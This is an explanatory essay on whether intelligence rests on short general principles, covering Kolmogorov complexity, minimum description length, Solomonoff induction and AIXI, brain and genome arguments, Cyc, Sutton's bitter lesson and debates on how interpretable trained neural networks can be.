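# Whether learning has compact general principles, and what simplicity does for understanding AI systems

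## What it means for a world, a learner or a model to be simple

Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and philosophy disagree about whether intelligence rests on a few short, general principles or on many particular skills and facts. The dispute is about the world as well as the mind, because a short learning method may work only where the world's regularities can also be stated briefly.

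If intelligence rests on short principles, people might find them and then understand the systems they build on them. Goyal and Bengio make this case in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), but caution, drawing on physics, that knowing the principles would not by itself let anyone predict what a system as complicated as a brain will do. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) proposes two such principles, parsimony and self-consistency, as enough to join many pieces of intelligence in one computational framework. The question matters in practice because developers of current AI systems design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

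### Five things that can be simple

"Compact" here means describable in few bits or few rules, so we first need to specify what is being described. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a table that lists the heights from which someone dropped an object and how long each fall took. Adding a neural network to this example lets us distinguish five things that people often conflate.

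The *laws* of the world are the first. Here, the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, which takes one line to state. The *data* are the table, with perhaps ten thousand rows, each containing a small timing error that the law does not predict. Suppose someone now trains a network to predict the time from the height. The *learning rule* is the procedure a person writes for turning data into a predictor, including the network's architecture and training algorithm, and it may fit on a page of code. The *trained model* is the network with its final weights, say 50,000 numbers. The *explanation* is what a person can state about how those numbers yield the right time. It might be a single sentence ("it takes a square root"), or it might be long because different parts of the network handle short and tall drops.

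Simplicity in one of these does not guarantee simplicity in the next. The law fits on one line while the timing errors fill pages, and a page of code can produce weights that would fill a book. Short laws of physics therefore don't imply that intelligence has a short recipe, nor would a short recipe imply that people will be able to read the networks it produces.

### Kolmogorov complexity

"One line" and "a page" are loose measures. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently arrived at a strict one in the 1960s, as Bédard recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

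K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal computer, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. The definition does not use probability, so it can capture regularities that statistics would miss. In the first ten billion digits of π, every digit appears about equally often, so a code based on digit frequencies needs more than 33 billion bits. A program of a few lines can print them all by summing a known series for π. Solomonoff induction also uses program length. It predicts by averaging over all programs that fit the data, with each program p weighted by 2^(−|p|).

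K(x) depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. A LISP interpreter written in Python, combined with a LISP program that outputs x, is a Python program that outputs x. The shortest Python program for x is therefore longer than the shortest LISP program by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two measures never differ by more than a fixed number of bits.

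That constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses that it can be arbitrarily large. This matters for claims that a law of nature or a principle of learning is short, because the statement may take a few hundred bits while much of the real length may lie in the mathematics that the reader must already know.

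Most strings have no short description, as counting shows. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. The number of programs shorter than 990 bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^989, or 2^990 − 1, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million has a description that saves more than twenty. A file that can be compressed to half its size is therefore very rare among files of that size, and its compressibility is evidence of some regularity in whatever produced it. This holds only if one fixes the method of description beforehand, because, as Grünwald notes, anyone who has already seen a string can devise a code in which the single digit 1 stands for it.

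No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard's proof is a formal version of Berry's paradox, the puzzle about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in nineteen. If a program M could compute K, one could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, uses M to find the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds some large number B. This program would consist of M, a few fixed instructions and the number B, which takes about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to write. If M and the instructions took 10,000 bits and B were 20,000, the whole program would be about 10,030 bits long. But it would print a string that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print, so M cannot exist.

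K(x) can still be approximated from above. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and, whenever one prints x, records its length if it is the shortest so far. This upper bound can only improve, but in general nobody can certify that it has stopped improving. Chaitin proved the stronger result that, for any formal system of axioms, there is a limit such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it, even though the complexity of all but finitely many strings does.

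As a result, it is easier to prove that something is compact than that it isn't, because one short program for it is enough to prove compactness, while years of failing to find one don't rule it out.

The same definition applies to trained models. The number of weights is a poor measure of a model's complexity, because many weights may be redundant. The size of the compressed file is a better upper bound, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses it this way. The definition also gives a second bound. Running the learning rule again on the same data with the same random choices reproduces the model, so the model's complexity cannot exceed that of the rule, the data and the random choices together, plus a constant. If the rule is a page of code and the data is a large body of text, the text accounts for nearly all of this bound.

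### Description length

Kolmogorov complexity does not separate structure from accident. A thousand flips of a fair coin have about the highest complexity that 1,000 bits can have, although the law behind them takes a few words. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, keeps the two apart. It also replaces "all programs" with a narrower class of hypotheses whose lengths people can actually calculate. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

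L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number it takes to state the data with the hypothesis in hand. If H assigns probabilities, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), so that data which H makes likely get short codes.

The instruction *print "01" 500 times* completely describes a 1,000-bit string that alternates between 0 and 1. It has twenty characters, or 160 bits at eight bits a character. A second string of the same length records flips of a fair coin. The hypothesis "fair coin" takes very few bits to state, but recording the flips then takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits in total. By the counting argument, a much shorter description is very unlikely to exist.

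The third string records flips of a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, and contains 900 ones and 100 zeros. Under that hypothesis each 1 costs −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, and each 0 costs −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. The ones come to 137 bits and the zeros to 332, which makes 469. The bias has a cost too. The number of ones could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and picking out one of 1,001 possibilities takes about ten bits, so the full description has about 479. (Grünwald shows that a coarser statement of the bias is good enough, at roughly half the cost.)

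The table gives L(D|H) in bits for each string under each hypothesis, leaving out the cost of the hypothesis itself.

| String of 1,000 bits | "Repeat 01" | Fair coin | Coin with 90% ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating digits | 0 | 1,000 | about 1,737 |
| Fair flips, 500 of them ones | impossible | 1,000 | about 1,737 |
| Biased flips, 900 of them ones | impossible | 1,000 | about 469 |

In the third string the law takes ten bits and the accidents take 469, so a very simple law has produced data that no one can describe briefly. A statistician who considered only coin-toss models would need 1,000 bits for the alternating string in the first row and would mistake it for noise. Adding hypotheses in which each digit depends on the one before would fix this case, but any workable class of hypotheses leaves some regular strings uncompressed. In Rissanen's view, noise is whatever the chosen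 class fails to compress, and another class might always compress more of the data. A recent measure called epiplexity also depends on the observer, since it counts the structure that someone with limited computing power can extract from data.

Grünwald defends the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for small samples, which can be clever or stupid but not false. He is answering critics who took it to be a belief that the world is simple, such as G. Webb, who asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald imagines data that follow the exponential curve with some noise, and a statistician who considers only polynomials, none of which equals that curve. With few points, a statistician who prefers short hypotheses selects a polynomial of low degree. As points accumulate, the degree rises, and over any bounded range the selected polynomial converges on the true curve.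 A learner can therefore benefit from favouring simple hypotheses even when the truth is more complicated than any of them.

### Inductive bias

Learning requires some such preference, because more than one continuation always fits the data. The line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but so do the curves y = x³ − 3x² + 3x and y = −x³ + 3x² − x. At x = 3, their values are 3, 9 and −3, respectively. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Every learning method must have one, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses. The no-free-lunch theorems express this mathematically by proving that no learner beats another on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

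A designer can build in the bias by forbidding some functions, for instance by allowing only straight lines. Wilson recommends a softer bias, which allows polynomials of high degree but adds a penalty to the error on the data. The penalty weighs the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. One version multiplies the square of the coefficient of x^j by γ^j, with γ greater than 1, and adds up the results. With γ = 2, the line above has a penalty of 2, and the two cubics have penalties of 62 and 46. A learner choosing among the three would take the line, but could still move to a cubic if the line fit further points poorly.

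*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls an inductive bias implicit when the learning algorithm chooses among models that fit the training data perfectly, without its designers having intended it to, and places deep learning in this class. A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias toward functions with short descriptions. It is a property of the learning rule but is distinct from the rule's length, since a few lines of code can favour intricate functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) explains that a neural network's architecture, training algorithm, error measure and any added penalty can all contribute to the bias.

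### Training a network and reading the result

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting pattern of activity is the network's *representation* of the input. Training usually starts from random weights. The training algorithm feeds in a batch of examples, measures the error of the outputs as a single number (the loss), and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. In the main phase of training a language model, the right answer is the next word or word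 fragment of a text. Any grammar or arithmetic the model has comes from these small corrections, since no one writes either into the weights.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a trained model by the computations its parts carry out. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood if knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. If they succeed, they may find a *circuit*, a small part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Choosing the parts is already difficult, because the units a designer specified are often the wrong ones to study, since a single unit may respond to several kinds of thing.

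*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares this research to biology, and compares a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, to physics. The two could turn out very differently. A short theory of how weights change during training would describe the learning rule, and someone could know all of it and still be unable to explain how a particular trained model arrives at its answers.

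## The view that intelligence has a short core

The best evidence that a short general principle of learning can exist is a predictor Ray Solomonoff defined in 1964, which learns any pattern a computer can generate. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out exactly, so people who expect a short principle that also works in practice usually take their evidence from the human brain.

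### Solomonoff's predictor

The predictor receives a sequence of 0s and 1s and must assign a probability to each possible next digit. To see where the probabilities come from, imagine a universal computer that reads its program from a tape, and someone who fills the tape by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the tape begins with a given 10-bit program is 2^(−10). The chance that the computer's output begins with the sequence x is therefore

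M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. (A program that only adds bits to a shorter one that already prints x does not count separately.) The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 stands for x with a 1 added at the end.

The predictor learns by discarding programs. When a new digit arrives, it drops every program that would have printed the other digit and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces this method to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest.

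Suppose only two programs have correctly printed everything so far, one of 10 bits and one of 20. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the short one. If the short program prints a 1 next and the long one a 0, the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. If a 0 then appears, the predictor discards the short program and relies only on the long one.

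These odds come from counting 20-bit tapes. A tape that starts with the short program prints the sequence so far whatever its other ten bits are, so 1,024 tapes run the short program and only one runs the long program. The short program is therefore favoured even when every tape is equally likely. But many long programs can together outweigh it, as they would by two to one if 2,048 different 20-bit programs fitted the data and all predicted a 0.

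The same weights limit how often the predictor can go wrong. Suppose the 10-bit program is the source of the sequence. It always matches the digits seen so far, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−10). Each new digit multiplies M(x) by the probability the predictor gave that digit. The predictor can therefore give the true digit a probability of one half or less at most ten times, however long the sequence runs. The probabilities it gives to wrong digits sum to at most 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, over the whole sequence. For a 20-bit source, the limits are twenty times and about 13.9.

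Hutter gives a similar bound for sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin. The total expected error, measured as the squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities, is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true probabilities μ. The bound depends on how complex these probabilities are, not on the individual random outcomes, which the predictor can't predict anyway. Hutter also notes that, for most sources, no predictor can avoid a number of errors proportional to K(μ).

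The bound is weak when the law itself is long. In Hutter's example, the data consist of one image, with a complexity of about a million bits, repeated forever. The bound guarantees only that there will be fewer than a million errors, although anyone who has seen the image once or twice will expect it again. A sharper bound subtracts the information about the source already contained in the data, and allows only a few errors after the first image.

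Solomonoff's predictor also handles general laws better than some older methods. Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days and calculated the chance that it would fail to rise on the next as 1 in 1,826,215. His method treats every possible frequency of sunrises as equally likely at the start, so it gives zero probability to the law that the sun *always* rises, and no number of sunrises can raise it. Solomonoff's predictor gives this law some weight from the beginning, because a very short program can print 1s forever, with each 1 standing for a sunrise. Each sunrise then increases that weight.

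Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action in a theoretical agent called AIXI, which *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes as Solomonoff induction combined with sequential decision theory. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program that takes actions as input and returns observations and rewards. It considers every such program, discards those that contradict its experience, and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose later actions the same way. The definition takes a few lines and doesn't mention language, vision or any other particular skill.

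### Why no one can build it

In a 1963 critique of Carnap, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that rules out any working predictor of this generality. *Solomonoff induction* gives a short version, which starts with any predictor that a computer can run. At each step, we write down a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it. Every predictor that a computer can run therefore misses some patterns, and Shane Legg later proved that covering more of them takes a longer program.

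A computer can still approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for more steps. But a prediction is the ratio of two such quantities. As the estimates of both rise, their ratio can move in either direction, so nobody can tell at any given stage whether further computing has improved the prediction.

The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. An engineer could design one on which the 10-bit program takes 20 bits and the 20-bit program takes 10, which would reverse the odds of 1,024 to 1. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the difference between two computers is at most a fixed number of bits. If a translator between them takes 1,000 bits, the predictor might give the true digit a probability of one half or less up to 1,000 additional times. That hardly matters over a billion digits, but it means the guarantee rules nothing out for a sequence of 500.

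Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the sequence, so that the predictor always continues a very long string, where the choice among reasonable computers matters less. Solomonoff at first regarded the dependence on the choice of computer as a serious flaw, but came to accept the choice as a way to express prior knowledge. Both answers are sensible, but they mean that some of what makes the predictor succeed lies outside the one-line definition.

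*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the standard answers to these two problems conflict. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of computer by saying that different versions converge as data accumulate, and the worry about incomputability by proposing computable approximations. But the approximations are not guaranteed to converge.

The choice of computer can harm AIXI more than it harms a predictor. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe choices that make the agent misbehave drastically, and note that no known theorem limits the harm. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted. But an agent that begins nearly certain that any departure from its routine will be disastrous never departs from it, so it never learns that it was wrong. The same results undermine Legg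 and Hutter's well-known measure of intelligence, which scores agents across all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Leike and Hutter conclude that this measure is entirely subjective, because the scores depend on which computer is used to define "simpler".

### Whether it justifies Occam's razor

Some writers have concluded from Solomonoff's bound that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because his predictor prefers simple continuations and converges on the truth whenever a computer could have generated the data. If they were right, this would be a mathematical reason to expect a short principle of learning to succeed.

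Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that this proof does not depend on simplicity. Any predictor that averages over a list of hypotheses will converge on the true one if it is on the list and has some weight. If we reverse the weights in the earlier example, the 10-bit program gets 2^(−20) and the 20-bit program gets 2^(−10). The predictor still converges on the 10-bit program if that program is the source. It may give the true digit a probability of one half or less up to twenty times, rather than up to ten, but after that the reversal makes no difference.

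Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. Running Solomonoff's recipe on different universal computers gives exactly the same predictors as averaging over all effective sources with different effective sets of positive weights. A source is effective if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below. Sterkenburg writes that "we got out what we put in, after all," because the predictors all rest on the assumption that the source is effective, and the proof shows that they succeed if that assumption holds.

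Hutter's paper, which appeared nine years earlier, contains a different defence of simplicity. Take any rival set of weights w that a short program can compute. For every source μ,

K(μ) ≤ −log₂ w(μ) + c

where c is roughly the length of that program. Replacing the rival weights with 2^(−K(μ)) therefore never adds more than about c bits to the bound on errors, whichever source is the true one, and for some sources it saves far more. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also defends these weights, on the ground that they do justice to both Occam and Epicurus.

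Hutter's inequality shows that weighting hypotheses by simplicity is a safe bet, but not that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg seems right that predictions eventually converge because the list of hypotheses includes the true source. But the weighting does affect the number of early errors, which matter a great deal to a learner with limited time. Whether it reduces them depends on whether the sources the learner meets have short programs on the computer it uses, and no theorem about prediction can settle that.

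Solomonoff suggested that his predictor could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approach. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* argues that this advice is nearly empty, because any method a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor under some choice of universal computer and limit on running time. An engineer therefore cannot use the ideal to decide which approximation to build.

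### The cortex

The brain is a working general learner that runs on about 20 watts. The biological case for a short core starts with the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which is a few millimetres thick and involved in sight, touch, movement, language and planning. Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist, argued in *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function* (1978) that this sheet has much the same structure everywhere, with the same types of cell in similar layers and narrow vertical columns of cells repeating across it. He proposed that every area performs the same basic operation, and that some areas handle sight and others hearing because their inputs and outputs differ.

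Experiments on ferrets support this. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets that had surgery soon after birth to redirect signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and formed a similar map of those angles. In a companion study, rewired ferrets responded to flashes of light as something seen rather than heard. However, the map was less orderly than a normal one, so auditory cortex was not fully interchangeable with visual cortex.

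The anatomy is not perfectly uniform either. The primary visual cortex of primates has far more neurons under each square millimetre than other areas do, and the areas that control movement largely lack one of the usual layers. Supporters can treat these as different settings of one algorithm, much as an engineer might use the same kind of network with more units for images than for sound. A more serious difficulty is that similar hardware can perform different computations. A memory chip looks the same everywhere and may still hold a hundred unrelated programs. For the cortex to hold many unrelated programs from birth, though, something would have to specify them in advance, and the obvious candidate is the genome.

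### The genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. Only about 1.5% of the genome, or about 12 megabytes, codes for proteins, but other stretches matter too because they control when and where genes are active.

Listing every connection in an adult brain would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, according to an estimate by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The brain has about 10^14 connections, and with about 10^11 neurons, it takes some 37 bits to name the neuron at the far end of each one. The total is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, so the genome can't list the connections one by one. It can only hold rules for growing them and for changing them with experience. The rules for learning must fit into whatever part of the genome's 775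 megabytes is not needed for the rest of the body.

But the genome's 775 megabytes is a loose limit. The source code of a large operating system with thousands of separate parts would fit into it, so the figure is also compatible with the view of evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of many specialised modules. The figure also leaves out the information in the machinery of the egg cell that reads the genome, just as the length of a program leaves out the computer. Zador argues from the same numbers that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning, and that evolution has compressed useful wiring into compact growth rules. In that case the genome would be short because it efficiently summarises what hundreds of millions of years of selection favoured, not because general learning is simple.

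### Byrnes's simple(ish) core

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of AI systems that would work like brains, combines these arguments with one from history. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet discovered. People have learned to do particle physics and run airlines with brains much like those of their ancestors 100,000 years ago. Those brains could not have evolved a separate mechanism for each of these skills, because the skills did not exist at that time. Byrnes infers that the brain contains a general learning algorithm, and that people could in principle write it down.

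The usual objection is that animals are born knowing a great deal. A foal stands within hours of birth, and a newly hatched chick pecks at small objects. Much of the machinery for such behaviour lies below the cortex, in regions like the brainstem and the hypothalamus. These regions do not look uniform, and they contain many small groups of cells with distinct functions.

Byrnes accepts this, and his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) makes these regions central. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. On his account, the Learning Subsystem starts with no useful knowledge. The Steering Subsystem supplies reflexes, drives and the signals to the learner that mark things as good or bad, and much of it is complicated and innate.

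This division accounts for the foal, but it also narrows the claim. The short core is now the learning rule of one part of the brain, and a complete recipe for a human mind would also need a long list of drives. The division is also disputed. Zador would expect innate wiring to shape learning in the cortex too, and if it does so heavily, each piece of that wiring would make the "core" longer. The historical argument is the strongest part of Byrnes's case because it doesn't depend on this division, but it is better evidence that human learning is general than that its algorithm is short. An algorithm with fifty interacting parts could also have learned physics. Byrnes's "ish" allows for this, but it makes the claim harder to test.

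### The hope for a legible algorithm

If someone found a short core, people might also be able to understand the systems they built on it. This hope motivated much of the early work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against building powerful systems with methods whose results their designers do not understand. He retold a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that appeared to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

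MIRI's researchers therefore looked for the theory first. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares compared their work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of a chess program that would play perfectly on an unlimited computer. Nobody could run the program, but it showed that people understood what playing chess well involved. AIXI is the nearest equivalent for general intelligence, but it leaves out some of what MIRI wanted to understand, including how a system should reason about itself. AIXI treats its environment as a computer program and is not itself computable, so it cannot appear in any of the worlds it considers. A document on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes one smaller problem in this programme, which is to design a method for assigning probabilities to claims, written in a formal language, about what computer programs do. The aim is a toy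 model of a reasoner that can't work out every consequence of what it knows.

In 2018 Soares announced a search for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the outset, as an alternative to training networks by gradient descent. Two years later MIRI reported that progress had been too slow and that it was moving away from this work. This suggests that such foundations would be hard to find quickly, but a small group's failure over a few years is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

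Even a short learning rule can produce knowledge that people cannot understand. After Solomonoff's predictor has processed a library of text, for instance, its next prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of countless programs that nobody wrote. Byrnes likewise expects that what a brain-like learner learns would be hard to interpret.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, addresses the question in "Is There a Simple Algorithm for Intelligence?", an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015). He adapts the argument from the genome by comparing humans with chimpanzees. By his figures, their genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He supposes that half of these bits concern the brain. At about one bit per letter of English, those 125 million bits equal some 25 million words, or thirty times the length of the King James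 Bible. Nielsen considers this large but still on a human scale, since a group of people could perhaps understand it together even if no individual could.

The figure measures only the difference between human and chimpanzee brains, which are both very capable. It leaves out everything they share, which may include most of the learning algorithm. Nielsen considers his arguments inconclusive but still leans towards a simple algorithm, mainly because optimists try more things and so discover more than pessimists, even when the pessimists have better arguments.

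## The view that a simple learner acquires complicated contents

Someone can believe that the learning rule is short and still expect the trained model to be enormous, because the model has to learn a vast number of particular facts about the world. On this view, finding the rule would help people build intelligent systems but would not let them see what those systems have learned.

### The bitter lesson

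The best-known statement of this view is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who works on systems that learn from rewards, argues that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human understanding of the game. Two decades later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off.

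He also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", including our ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries. He therefore argues that designers should build in only the methods for finding such things.

The history supports the claim about methods better than the claim about contents. The rules of chess and Go fit on a page, so the success of search in those games is no evidence that the world is complicated. The vision networks Sutton praises also have some knowledge built in. They use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. This builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A learning rule with a few such assumptions is still short, but it has some content. A project that tried to write all the content down gives better evidence of how much there is.

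### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to record common sense by hand in formal logic. He wanted it to include the facts that writers never state because every reader knows them. For example, Lenat (1995) notes that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

A computer can reason with such statements, and people can check the reasoning. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program has six rules, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when something makes them happy. It assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The steps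 explain the answer, and each relies on a rule that a person wrote.

The difficulty was the number of rules. Before entering a rule, Lenat's staff tried to generalise it, so a note that two horses don't share a leg became a rule that physical objects don't share parts. A single rule about biological classification replaced roughly a hundred million statements like "no moose is a mouse". Even so, Cyc grew to tens of millions of handwritten assertions, which took four decades and 2,000 person-years. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading and experimenting. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the final cost at about $200 million and concludes that Cyc never reached that point. Cyc had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to help the Cleveland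 Clinic find patients for clinical studies, although even this required adding new information.

Cyc's methods of reasoning multiplied as well. It had a general theorem prover that could in principle handle any question, but the team switched it off after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. By 2023 Cyc relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and one for balancing chemical equations. Its history therefore counts against short methods of logical reasoning as well as against handwritten knowledge.

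Other things may have held Cyc back. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research because it was a closed system. With better-chosen concepts, Cyc might also have needed fewer rules. But it still had tens of millions of assertions after a long effort to generalise, so it is good evidence that everyday knowledge is large.

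### Code and weights

Neural networks acquire this knowledge without anyone writing it down. Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat*, a complete and fully public recipe for training a small chatbot, lets us compare the size of the learning rule with the size of the result. The code is about 8,000 lines long (Willison, 2025), or roughly 320 kilobytes if a line averages 40 characters. The version that costs $100 to train learns from about 24 gigabytes of text and has some 561 million weights. At two bytes per weight, these take up 1.1 gigabytes, about 3,500 times as much space as the code. A larger version, which costs about $800 to train, has 1.9 billion weights, which take up about 12,000 times as much. Larger open models widen the gap. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights, whose developers also released their training code and data mixtures. Its weights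 would fill 32 gigabytes.

File size exaggerates how much a network has learned. Before training, the weights are random numbers that fill just as much space, although a few lines of code and a starting number for the random generator can reproduce them all. Since the code and the starting number are both short, any further complexity in the trained weights must come from the training text. (The 8,000 lines leave out PyTorch, the much longer library that does the arithmetic, but nobody wrote common sense into that either.)

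### Byrnes's dilemma

Steven Byrnes expects intelligence to have a simple(ish) core, but he does not expect its contents to be simple. He explained why in a 2025 comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). He was puzzled by Yudkowsky's apparent belief that people could have built AI in some less inscrutable way, and asked whether the source code of such a system would contain facts such as tyres usually being black.

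If the code specified the colour of tyres, programmers would have to write in countless other facts too, and the code would become "horrifically complicated and inscrutable". Otherwise, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers the colour for itself. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and Yudkowsky has always considered GPT-3 itself inscrutable.

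Facts such as the colour of tyres can't be derived from a few laws alone. Tyres are black because manufacturers mix a sooty powder called carbon black into the rubber to strengthen it. A system that knew all of chemistry would still have to find out that manufacturers had decided to do this.

The dilemma is convincing about size but less convincing about legibility, because something very large can still be easy to consult. Anyone can look up an entry in a telephone directory that has a million of them. Cyc is similar, since each of its rules is written in terms that a person chose. A trained network has no such entries, and the question is whether another kind of learner would have them.

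### Whether matrices are to blame

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that large language models are hard to understand because of their subject matter. Critics often blame the matrices, the large grids of numbers formed by a network's weights. But researchers have worked out how some small networks function, and have found individual units in larger ones that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, even though these networks consist of matrices too. People can write about anything that exists, could exist or could not exist, so a model that predicts all human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand whatever its parts were.

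1a3orn also thinks that the known alternatives would be worse. Units in a more brain-like system would fire at different times, which would make their interactions harder to follow, and in analogue hardware, measuring the strength of a single connection might take great effort. Researchers can at least read every weight in a digital matrix exactly.

Nobody can test this prediction until another kind of system predicts text equally well. It also leaves open how much of the difficulty is necessary. A good model must be at least as complicated as its subject matter requires, but a network could be far more complicated than that. 1a3orn compares today's pessimists to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs over Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, which Kepler then used to discover his laws. But Kepler succeeded because the planets follow a few short laws, and the facts of everyday life probably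 don't.

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) questions whether the alternatives to deep learning are as readable as they look. He takes a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems transparent largely because of its labels. The mathematics would be the same if we replaced them with random strings, or used the diagram to describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Wentworth holds that interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, and that this is as hard for an unlabelled diagram as for a neural network.

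Lenat's earlier program AM, from 1976, for example, used rules to search for new mathematical concepts. When it rediscovered the prime numbers, it stored them under a name like "concept-421", and Lenat recognised them and gave them their usual name. He could do this because there were only a few hundred concepts and he knew the subject well.

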